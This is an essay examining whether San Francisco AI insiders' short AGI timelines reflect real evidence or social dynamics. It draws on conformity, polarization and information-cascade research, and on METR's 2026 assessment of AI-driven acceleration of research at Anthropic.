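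The tribes mostly agree about jobs. Sun interviewed researchers at the leading companies off the record and asked what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs. Libertarians and leftists alike mostly said they had no idea. The vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years, whereas the median expert on the LEAP panel expected white-collar employment to grow slightly by the end of 2030. The comparison is rough because her sample consists of friends, acquaintances and some strangers. But it fits the earlier survey evidence that insiders stand out more for how fast they think AGI will change the economy than for when they expect it to arrive.

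The scene also invites its critics. *What I Saw Around The Curve*, Pariser's account of the 2025 conference, describes a debate between people with short timelines and the "Normal Technology" school, which expects AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier inventions did. Both sides thought that the length of coding task AI could do alone might quadruple within a year and that revenue might reach $60 billion to $70 billion a year in 2026. (Anthropic alone was earning at about that rate by the autumn.) They also agreed that there was a wide gap between laboratory progress and real-world use. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which the critics thought was a long way off if it ever came. An echo chamber would be unlikely to invite critics to speak, though a yearly invitation does not make them part of anyone's daily life.

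In 2025, some well-known believers in short timelines moved their dates back. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before after losing confidence in the company, led the work on the widely read *AI 2027* scenario and then moved his median from 2028 to around 2030. He had more to lose than most because his name was attached to the earlier year. He and the podcasters and founders in the city who argue openly for a decade or more show that a person can revise a timeline in public and keep an audience.

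People who are confident about AI are not always confident that the boom funding it will last. *At SF Tech Week, a vibe check* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes people at San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026 who were excited about AI but worried about "when the music might stop". Such people may well believe in AGI and still expect their own employer to go bankrupt.

### How much the city changes minds

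Alexei Oreskovic, Fortune's technology editor, suggested in November 2026 that San Francisco makes it harder to judge what is absurd. *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes his visits to a former mattress showroom where humanoid robots fight for an audience, and to a start-up that hopes to connect brains to computers using particles inhaled through the nose. Driverless cars pass billboards that urge employers to stop hiring people. During the internet boom, he argues, people disagreed about business plans but still shared a picture of how the world worked. Now the engineers who build AI models admit that they don't fully understand them, and a resident who has seen several seemingly impossible things become routine is slower to dismiss the next one. That habit would help residents recognize a real break with the past, but it would also make them more likely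 to mistake a bubble for one.

Reporters also tend to go where the belief is strongest. Sun asked to meet the most AGI-pilled people her friends knew, and robot fights make a better story than an engineer who works regular hours and has no opinion about AI timelines. In *It might not be true but it is real*, the local investor Hunter Walk (2025) responded to Sun's essay on the city's status anxieties. He wrote that what she described was "definitely real" but wondered whether it was also true.

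Sun's own change of mind shows how hard it is to separate the causes. She avoided talk of the singularity for two years, then began to study it as one friend after another converted. During the same period, she read research papers, used language models every day and sought out believers. She became convinced that AI "really matters", but would not yet call herself a believer and still thought a runaway intelligence explosion unlikely. Her friends, the papers or the models may have changed her mind, but nobody can tell from her account, or from any other resident's, how much each contributed. Measuring the effect of friends alone would require changing the company people keep while leaving their evidence the same, as psychologists do in experiments on conformity.

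## Theory and experiments on how groups come to agree

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch ran an experiment with lines drawn on cards, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). Eight people had to pick which of three lines was as long as a fourth, but seven of them were secretly working for Asch. The seven answered correctly for two rounds and then began to agree on a line that was plainly too long or too short. In ordinary conditions people got fewer than 1% of these questions wrong. With the group against them, they got 36.8% wrong, and over twelve questions about 70% went along with the group at least once.

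Some of them later told interviewers that they must have misjudged the line. Others probably did not want to stand out, since people make far fewer of these errors when they can answer privately. A group can therefore change what someone believes, or only what they will say aloud. A private survey can find people who are keeping their real views quiet. The guests at the Summit on Existential Security still gave fairly early dates when they filled in a poll instead of speaking in front of others, so they do not seem to be hiding long timelines.

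Asch also found that errors fell by three-quarters when one other person gave the right answer. People in San Francisco who doubt short timelines have several allies, including Andrej Karpathy and Dwarkesh Patel. But the date of AGI is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so an engineer who is unsure about it has good reason to care what her colleagues think. How far their agreement should move her depends on how they came to agree.

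### Bubbles, echo chambers and how to repair them

People usually choose friends because they like them, and then get much of their news from them. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes this as one way to form an epistemic bubble, which leaves out relevant voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics interested in opera, ballet and avant-garde art. Everything the friends report may be true, and this person could still fail to notice that the country was sliding into fascism.

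An engineer whose friends all train AI models may likewise hear excellent information about training and almost nothing about how hospitals buy software. That might be one reason insiders expect AI to change the economy so quickly.

In an echo chamber, members hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. By Nguyen's definition, members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and to belong they must share certain core beliefs, which include reasons for that distrust. Criticism can then strengthen the group. If a cult leader has warned his followers that outsiders will call them a cult, every outsider who does so makes him look more reliable. An AI version of the warning might be "people who can't read an exponential will tell you this is hype". Sceptics can protect themselves in the same way, by deciding in advance that any warning about AI is marketing.

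Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Someone in a bubble lacks information, so an engineer might only need to have dinner with a few hospital administrators. In an echo chamber the same dinner could backfire, because the engineer would already expect the administrators to be wrong and would take what they said as confirmation. Nguyen thinks the way out of an echo chamber is to rebuild trust, and gives the example of Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father raised him to lead the movement. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black came to trust Stevenson, slowly realised how badly his upbringing had misled him, and spent years rebuilding his view of the world.

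Distrust of outsiders is sometimes correct. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been wise to distrust most people. An AI researcher who discounts a critic for repeatedly underestimating language models is using the critic's track record, but if she discounts all critics because they do not work in AI, she is doing what members of an echo chamber do.

San Francisco's AI scene as a whole does not fit the definition of an echo chamber well. Karpathy, Patel and the founders of Mechanize have kept their standing there despite their longer timelines, so agreement is not a condition of membership. Agreement came closer to being a condition in the job interviews where Ilya Sutskever asked candidates whether they felt the AGI, and a single team or shared house could be far more closed than the city around it. The critics who speak at The Curve are better evidence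 against a bubble than against an echo chamber, since an echo chamber can survive any amount of contact with outsiders. It would help to know whether the audience leaves thinking the critics might be right.

### Why discussion makes groups more extreme

Before 1961, most people who studied committees assumed that these groups favoured compromise and avoided risk. Then J.A.F. Stoner gave graduate students of industrial management twelve problems, such as what chance of success a new company should have before someone leaves a secure job to join it. The students answered alone, reached a unanimous decision in a group, and then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members had beforehand. In the final private answers, 39% of opinions had moved towards risk, 16% towards caution, and 45% had not changed.

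Later researchers found problems on which groups became more cautious, including whether someone with severe stomach pains should board a plane. Discussion generally moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned, and moves it furthest when they leaned strongly to begin with. Psychologists call this group polarization. It also occurs with estimates of facts, such as how far below sea level Sodom lies. Friends who already think AGI will come soon should therefore, on average, expect it even sooner after an evening of discussing it.

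Sunstein gives two main causes, both with a great deal of experimental support. One is social comparison. People want to see themselves, and want others to see them, as having a certain position relative to the group. An engineer may think of herself as someone who takes AGI more seriously than most people, and express this by predicting it will arrive in 2032. When she finds that her friends predict 2031, she has to predict 2030 to keep seeing herself that way.

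The other cause is a limited pool of arguments. Suppose each of six friends knows three reasons to expect AGI soon that none of the others know, and all six know the same one reason to expect it late. If they share all of these over dinner, each leaves knowing eighteen reasons for an early date and one for a late date. Nobody has lied or given in to pressure, but the friends' shared leaning decided which arguments came up. In experiments by the political scientist James Fishkin, groups receive prepared material with competing claims on each issue, and they do not polarize systematically.

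Polarization appears outside the laboratory too. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 residents of two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The residents discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups of about six, each drawn from a single city, and gave their opinions anonymously before and after. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative, so the cities ended up further apart. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. Because the later answers were anonymous, the participants had probably changed their minds rather than just gone along with their group.

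The study was small and concerned political questions on which people already had loyalties. Still, it compared two cities, which studies of San Francisco do not. Groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs moved in opposite directions after the same kind of conversation, so on any question with a right answer, the groups in at least one city were moving away from it. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI timelines, although it would be cheap to do. Researchers could collect private forecasts before and after an hour's discussion from groups at AI companies and from groups of, say, economists who expect slow change.

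A group can be right to become more extreme, though. Suppose six people each have separate evidence that justifies 70% confidence in AGI by 2035, and each would have been at 50% without it. After sharing their evidence, all six should be more than 99% confident. An outsider who saw them move from 70% to 99% could not tell whether they had pooled six pieces of evidence or repeated one piece six times.

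### Information cascades

In the dinner example, people explain their reasons, but often people see only what others decided. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) worked out what happens in such cases when sensible people face the same choice one after another.

Suppose ten engineers take turns saying whether AGI will arrive within five years. Each starts at even odds and has a private hint that is right two times in three. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own hint.

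1. The first engineer's hint points to yes, so she says yes.
2. The second engineer's hint also points to yes, so he says yes. Everyone can now work out that there have been two hints for yes. Each hint doubles the odds, which makes them 4 to 1, or 80%.
3. The third engineer's hint points to no. That halves the odds to 2 to 1, but yes is still the better answer at 67%, so she says yes.
4. The fourth engineer realises that the third would have said yes whatever her hint was. Her answer told him nothing, so he is in the same position as she was, and he says yes too.

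Everyone after that does the same. All ten engineers now agree, but their agreement justifies only 80% confidence, the same as the first two alone. If they had shown one another their hints and all ten hints had pointed to yes, the odds would have been 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

By the tenth person, such a run has begun about 98% of the time, and one run in five settles on the wrong answer. The result is slightly worse in the original version, where someone who is torn flips a coin. The second choice is then a less reliable sign of the second hint, so two matching choices justify only 71% confidence. In both versions, each person gives the best answer available to her, without any wish to conform, but her choice hides information from everyone behind her. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes the result as a complete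 blockage of learning.

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published a laboratory test in 1997. They picked at random between an urn with two light balls and one dark ball and an urn with two dark balls and one light ball. Each volunteer privately drew a ball from the chosen urn, announced a guess about which urn it was, and earned money if the guess was right. Like the engineers' hints, a ball pointed to the correct urn two times in three. Cascades formed in roughly seven in ten of the rounds where they could have, and some led people to the wrong urn.

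Real people do not follow the theory exactly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reviews experiments in which some people ignored the crowd and announced what their own draw suggested. This helped those who came later by giving them new information. But people also failed to realise that they should ignore the later announcements in a cascade, so they became more confident with each copied announcement. In one study, people did not always break away even when their private signal was strong enough to justify it.

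A cascade built on two hints should also be fragile. Suppose that after the tenth engineer, a reliable stranger truthfully reports a hint pointing to no. The odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next engineer with a contrary hint is torn and says no, and people start to use their own information again. So if belief in short timelines were mainly a cascade, one disappointing model release might change the minds of a large part of the scene at once. That did not happen in 2025. Some well-known believers moved their dates back by a year or two but still expected AGI soon, so they appear to have had more than two hints to go on.

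Cascades are most likely when people can see what others decided but not why. A doctoral student at Berkeley who watches half her cohort leave early for AI companies does not see why each of them left, and the later ones may have left because the earlier ones did. An investor who learns that a famous fund has bought shares in chip makers does not see the fund's reasons either. Cascades are less likely among researchers who argue about a published chart of AI progress, since they can all examine the chart.

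### How many opinions a hundred people hold

In most groups, ten people's opinions fall somewhere between ten independent hints and ten copies of one hint. Statisticians use a correlation, *ρ* (rho), to measure how much people's errors go together. It is 0 when knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when everyone makes the same error.

Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair of them has the same correlation. The typical squared error of their average is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* times that of one forecaster. With no correlation it would be 1/*n*. The group is therefore worth as many independent forecasters as this formula gives:

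*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

A hundred people whose errors have a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.3 count as about three independent people (100/30.7). Adding more people barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent people can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 3.33 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives similar limits for a more general case and shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

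One outsider can therefore add more information than hundreds of extra insiders. With a correlation of 0.3, going from a hundred insiders to a thousand adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent forecaster, while an outsider who is just as accurate and whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds one.

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for AI timelines, so 0.3 is only an illustration. It describes how far forecasters' errors are correlated, not their opinions. Two forecasters who both say 2030 because they have understood the evidence correctly agree without sharing an error. The same arithmetic applies to sceptics: a hundred economists who learned from the same history of electricity and computers may also count as only about three independent forecasters.

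Errors can become correlated through selection alone. Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses friends because they believe in it too. Even if they all reached the belief separately, their agreement should hardly reassure him, since he chose them for it. The same goes for someone who moves to San Francisco because he expects AGI and finds that his new friends expect it too.

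Repeated conversation makes this worse because people count the same opinion more than once. In a simple model that Zollman describes, everyone keeps replacing their estimate with an average of their neighbours' estimates until they all agree, and people with many connections end up with too much influence. Suppose a popular host expects AGI in 2028, and ten guests, who talk only to the host, each expect it in 2038. The eleven forecasts average to early 2037. But if each guest repeatedly averages their forecast with the host's, and the host averages with everyone's, they settle on the middle of 2034, because the host's opinion counts for 35% instead of 9%. In two experiments with volunteers, group estimates also leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected people.

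The greater influence of the best-connected people is not a problem if they are also the most accurate, and groups in these models do best when influence matches reliability. In the AI scene, a few essays, scenarios and podcasts reach nearly everyone. Whether that helps or hurts depends on how good the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and a handful of others turn out to be.

In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sam Clarke asked anyone who reports an AI timeline to say whose opinion it relies on. Otherwise, a reader who collects five forecasts may not realise that three of the forecasters were deferring to the other two. Some forecasters now give two numbers, an "independent impression" based only on their own reasoning and an "all-things-considered" view that also takes account of other people's opinions. The independent impressions are the ones to combine,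 but they are only partly independent, because it is hard to forget a respected colleague's forecast before making one's own.

Deference can still be reasonable. Nguyen accepts an argument by the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey that agreement among people who rely on others is still some evidence if they had good reasons for choosing whom to trust. Most scientists have never analysed climate data, but they know how to recognise a competent climatologist. An engineer does something similar when she defers to a colleague because that colleague correctly predicted the last three models. If she defers because the colleague is famous, her agreement only repeats the colleague's opinion and adds no evidence for it.

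### When researchers hear too much from one another

In the models so far, people receive information regardless of what they believe. But researchers have to look for information, and their beliefs affect where they look. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman found that a research community in this situation can become more reliable when its members know less about one another's results.

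He begins with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. The new treatment is better, but the researchers put the chance of that at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that seems more promising to her, so only two of them test the new one. By bad luck, both get results that point slightly against it, which happens 16% of the time in this example. If everyone shares results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate drops to 46%, and all four return to the old treatment. Work on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her estimate would have fallen only to 56%, and she would have run another trial.

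Zollman then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Groups found the better method most often when arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, and least often when everyone saw everyone's results. He also tried every possible network of three to six people and found that the best predictor of failure was the share of possible connections that existed. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few researchers, so somebody is still working on the unpopular method when better evidence arrives. But good results also spread slowly, and the sparse networks took much longer to reach the right answer.

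Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the finding holds only for some values of the model's parameters. Zollman accepted in a later review that sparse communication helps mainly with hard problems, where the two options are close or the results are noisy. On easy problems, people find the answer by themselves, and keeping them apart only wastes time. In laboratory experiments, groups working on difficult puzzles have also sometimes found better solutions when members saw less of one another's work.

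Building AGI is presumably a hard problem of this kind. Researchers at rival companies in San Francisco share houses and go to the same parties, so a disappointing result at one company can put off people at the others. If they all drop an alternative to scaling language models after a few bad experiments, nobody will find out whether it could have worked. The same contact should also help them notice quickly when something does work, which is roughly what insiders claim for themselves. The model is a poorer guide to predictions of when AGI will arrive, because someone who only makes predictions can watch progress on every approach, whatever she believes.

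### Observations that could separate the two explanations

Well-informed groups and closed groups can both reach agreement, as geologists do about the age of the Earth and members of a doomsday sect do about the date of its end. Suppose a well-informed group would reach a given level of agreement 80% of the time and a closed group 90% of the time. If an observer thought the two kinds of group equally likely and then learned that the group agreed, they would still give a 47% chance that it was well informed. Confidence, intelligence and a sense of being ahead of everyone else are just as uninformative, since both kinds of group can have them. An outsider could learn more from four other observations, which researchers have only partly checked for AI circles.

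One test is how a group's members respond to evidence against their view. A well-informed group should change its forecasts moderately after a surprise, in either direction. A pure cascade would tend to collapse, and an echo chamber would hardly change its forecasts. The individual cases look fairly healthy, since Kokotajlo has moved his date later and Karpathy has become more impressed by coding agents. But both are public figures known for such statements, and nobody has tracked how a representative sample of insiders responds to repeated evidence against their view. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, months of debate barely changed the views of either the people worried about AI or the sceptics.

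Members of a well-informed group should also be able to state their opponents' arguments well. Bryan Caplan, the economist who bet against AI passing his exams, proposed an "ideological Turing test" of this ability. Each side writes the best case for the other, and judges try to tell the imitations from arguments written by people who hold the view. A person in a bubble would fail because she had never heard the arguments, while someone in an echo chamber might know them only as examples of stupidity or bad faith. No one seems to have run the test on AI timelines. The 2025 debate at The Curve, where both sides could say exactly where they disagreed, is a weak substitute because the organisers had presumably picked speakers who were good at this.

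The evidence is better on whether people reach the belief independently. Demis Hassabis, in London, shares it, superforecasters have moved towards the experts' view, and the LEAP panel's forecasts barely depended on people with ties to effective altruism. A single social network is therefore unlikely to be producing the belief.

Researchers in London, Beijing and San Francisco look at the same scaling laws, benchmark scores and time-horizon charts, so their evidence is not independent. If those measures exaggerate how useful AI is in ordinary jobs, everyone who relies on them will make the same error, even if they have never met.

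Accuracy on questions that have already been settled is the most useful of the four, because friendships among forecasters don't affect whether their forecasts come true. Researchers have also checked it the most. Believers in early AGI had unremarkable scores on predictions for 2025, which support neither special insight nor serious delusion. However, a group could be excellent at predicting next year's AI test scores and still be wrong about how those scores lead to AGI.

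A long list of correct forecasts can also be less impressive than it looks, because errors can be correlated across questions just as they can across people. Most questions about AI in a single year depend on how fast the models improved that year. If the errors on twenty such questions correlate at 0.5, the same formula makes them worth about two independent questions, and a group that got all twenty right may have been right only about how fast the models improved.

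## What insiders know before the public does

An engineer at a frontier AI company may use a model for months before anyone outside can try it. She may also know how well training is going for the next one, which ideas have failed, how many chips the company plans to buy and how much of its work AI already does. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions private evidence at Anthropic, including tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models.

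Insiders can also do more with the same model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's rough guess that companies run their AIs with about 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do.

Some of this knowledge ought to make insiders more cautious. Companies announce successes but rarely publish failures, so an insider who has watched a dozen promising ideas fail and still expects AGI soon has considered evidence that outsiders rarely see. But few employees see everything on the list. Someone who works on billing may know little more about the next model than a journalist does.

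### Months of foresight, decades of disagreement

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For about seven months, its staff could see what GPT-4 did while everyone else judged AI by weaker models.

The delay was shorter for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Even a six-week lead can matter when a model is much more capable than the one before it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher on an index of AI ability than the model Anthropic had released in February. At the earlier pace, a gain of that size took roughly six months.

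Outsiders sometimes hear what a model can do before they can use it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the announcement among its sources. The announcement shows only that the model existed by May, so insiders had known what it could do for at least as long as OpenAI took to check the proof and write it up, and possibly much longer.

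Companies can also withhold figures from the public. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Outsiders learned this in November, about three months after the public report.

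These delays are small compared with the disagreement about timelines. If two people extrapolate in the same way from the best model they know about, and one of them hears about each model seven months earlier, her date for AGI will be seven months earlier too. The median forecast was 2033 among guests at the Summit on Existential Security and 2050 among LEAP's experts, a gap of 17 years. Seven months is about 3% of that gap, and a full year's head start would be about 6%.

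News about the speed of progress could explain much more. A LEAP expert who in 2026 forecast 2050 was expecting 24 more years of progress at the pace she assumed. If she learned that the pace had permanently doubled, she would halve that to 12 years and forecast 2038. An insider who heard the news three months before her could disagree with her by 12 years, but only until she heard it too. If they still disagreed a year later, it would be because they interpreted the news differently or because one of them didn't believe it.

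### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

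The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, someone could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one big jump with Mythos. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Insiders did know something that outsiders did not, although adding the newest internal models raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9.

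Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

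Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment, but it belongs to the same Berkeley circles as many of the people it was assessing, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

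The finding is more persuasive because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress, as Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

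Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's two- to threefold speed-up in discovery would therefore take four to nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her estimate of the labour needed to about ten times, as if each researcher worked ten times as fast. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

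Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but that result depends heavily on whether it compounds. The same model also shows that a company's staff could be amazed by a real gain in productivity while its capability graph looked much the same as before. If AI doubled what researchers got done, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by only about 20%.

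### Why Google DeepMind disagreed

Something similar may have happened at Google DeepMind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's index of model capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The new model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment.

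On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. His remark does not strictly contradict the October report, because AI can do all of that without changing the trend on the graph. But the two would give readers very different impressions of the company.

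The difference between Google and Anthropic may partly be real. Google was trying to catch up on AI agents, and Turing Post cites a report that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had demanded urgent action from a special internal team. A company with weaker agents would get less help from them. But the companies also use different indexes, and METR's estimate for Anthropic alone ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, with the low end similar to Google's result.

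Executives and safety teams have different reasons to slant their accounts of how much AI is speeding up progress. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as an important threshold, so its safety team avoids awkward consequences by reporting that the threshold hasn't been reached. An executive explaining a run of product launches has no such reason for caution, and investors may welcome the claim that AI is speeding up progress. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has described the industry's trillion-dollar spending as a bet on AI that improves itself and admitted that current revenue cannot justify it, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

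People also disagree when they have seen the same private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Better access would not necessarily settle the broader split that Newman, Khan and colleagues describe in *When AI Builds AI*. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

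### Developers who felt faster and were slower

People who use a tool every day can still misjudge its effect. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR paid them $150 an hour and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

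Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR also asked economists and AI experts for predictions, and they expected time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The trial was small, and the programmers knew their projects so well that AI had unusually little to add. This makes it poor evidence about AI in other settings, and worse evidence about the tools of late 2026. It is much better evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI has just sped them up or slowed them down. Waiting for an AI's answer and correcting it may feel easier than writing code, and people may assume that easier work took less time.

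METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who gained most from AI stayed away, the estimates were too low. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it based this partly on conversations with developers, whose accounts the first trial had given it good reason to distrust.

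Surveys inside the companies have the same weakness. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report deserves similar caution. Programmers in the first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated by roughly half. The same correction would reduce twelve to eight, which would still be extraordinary, but nobody knows whether the error is the same size for newer tools.

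Counting code doesn't rely on engineers' impressions, but it measures volume rather than productivity. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if each line is as useful as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and assuming that each line is as useful is a big assumption, since AI can produce many lines that a careful programmer would not have needed.

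### Generalising from programming

AI is unusually good at programming, partly because a computer can run and test code immediately, which lets developers train a model on millions of such checks. A hospital that reorganises its wards may wait a year to find out whether the change worked, and it can't rerun that year to test an alternative. Programmers can also start using a new tool the same day, without needing a regulator's approval or retraining a large staff. A programmer who has watched AI transform her job in a few months may therefore expect other jobs to change just as quickly, even though hers was among the easiest to change.

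A researcher can make the same mistake about her own job. Suppose she spends 40% of her week writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster. A week's work now takes 64% of a week, so she is about 1.6 times as productive. If she thinks mainly about the coding, she may feel ten times as productive. The rest of her job may also be harder to automate. Anthropic contrasts junior staff, who might fix a broken button that someone else has described, with senior staff, who decide which problems are worth working on.

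Insiders have a good reply to part of this. To speed up AI research, AI has to be good at AI research, but it doesn't have to be able to run a hospital, so programmers at AI companies are watching one of the jobs that matter most for the forecast. If AI researchers eventually build a system that can learn any job, the slow progress in hospitals before then will have been a poor guide. But the reply is much stronger support for the claim that AGI is near than for the claim that it will quickly change the world, because hospitals would still have to decide to use it.

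It also leaves open whether researchers' tests measure the right abilities. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR considers their link to broader real-world ability uncertain. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that existing data, mostly test scores, may not show how much real research AI has automated. They suggest also tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. That share would be harder to misjudge than a sense of working faster, but it could also rise because chips became more expensive.

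### How inside knowledge gets out

Companies struggle to keep what they know secret. They publish papers, and their staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2026 Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Others trade rumours at parties, and Aschenbrenner named such gossip as one source of his essays.

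Outsiders can also test models once they are public. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used public models to study the abilities that matter for AI research, and found rapid improvement there too. People without contacts at Anthropic could therefore find evidence of fast progress in late 2026.

Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, which suggests that some information does stay secret. But the company's staff had already made their conclusions public. Mowshowitz argues that people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short, and wonders why anyone was surprised when METR examined the information and largely agreed. Outsiders may have been surprised because they had heard the conclusions without the reasons, from people with something to sell. METR could not publish all the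 reasons either, but it had seen them and was not selling a product.

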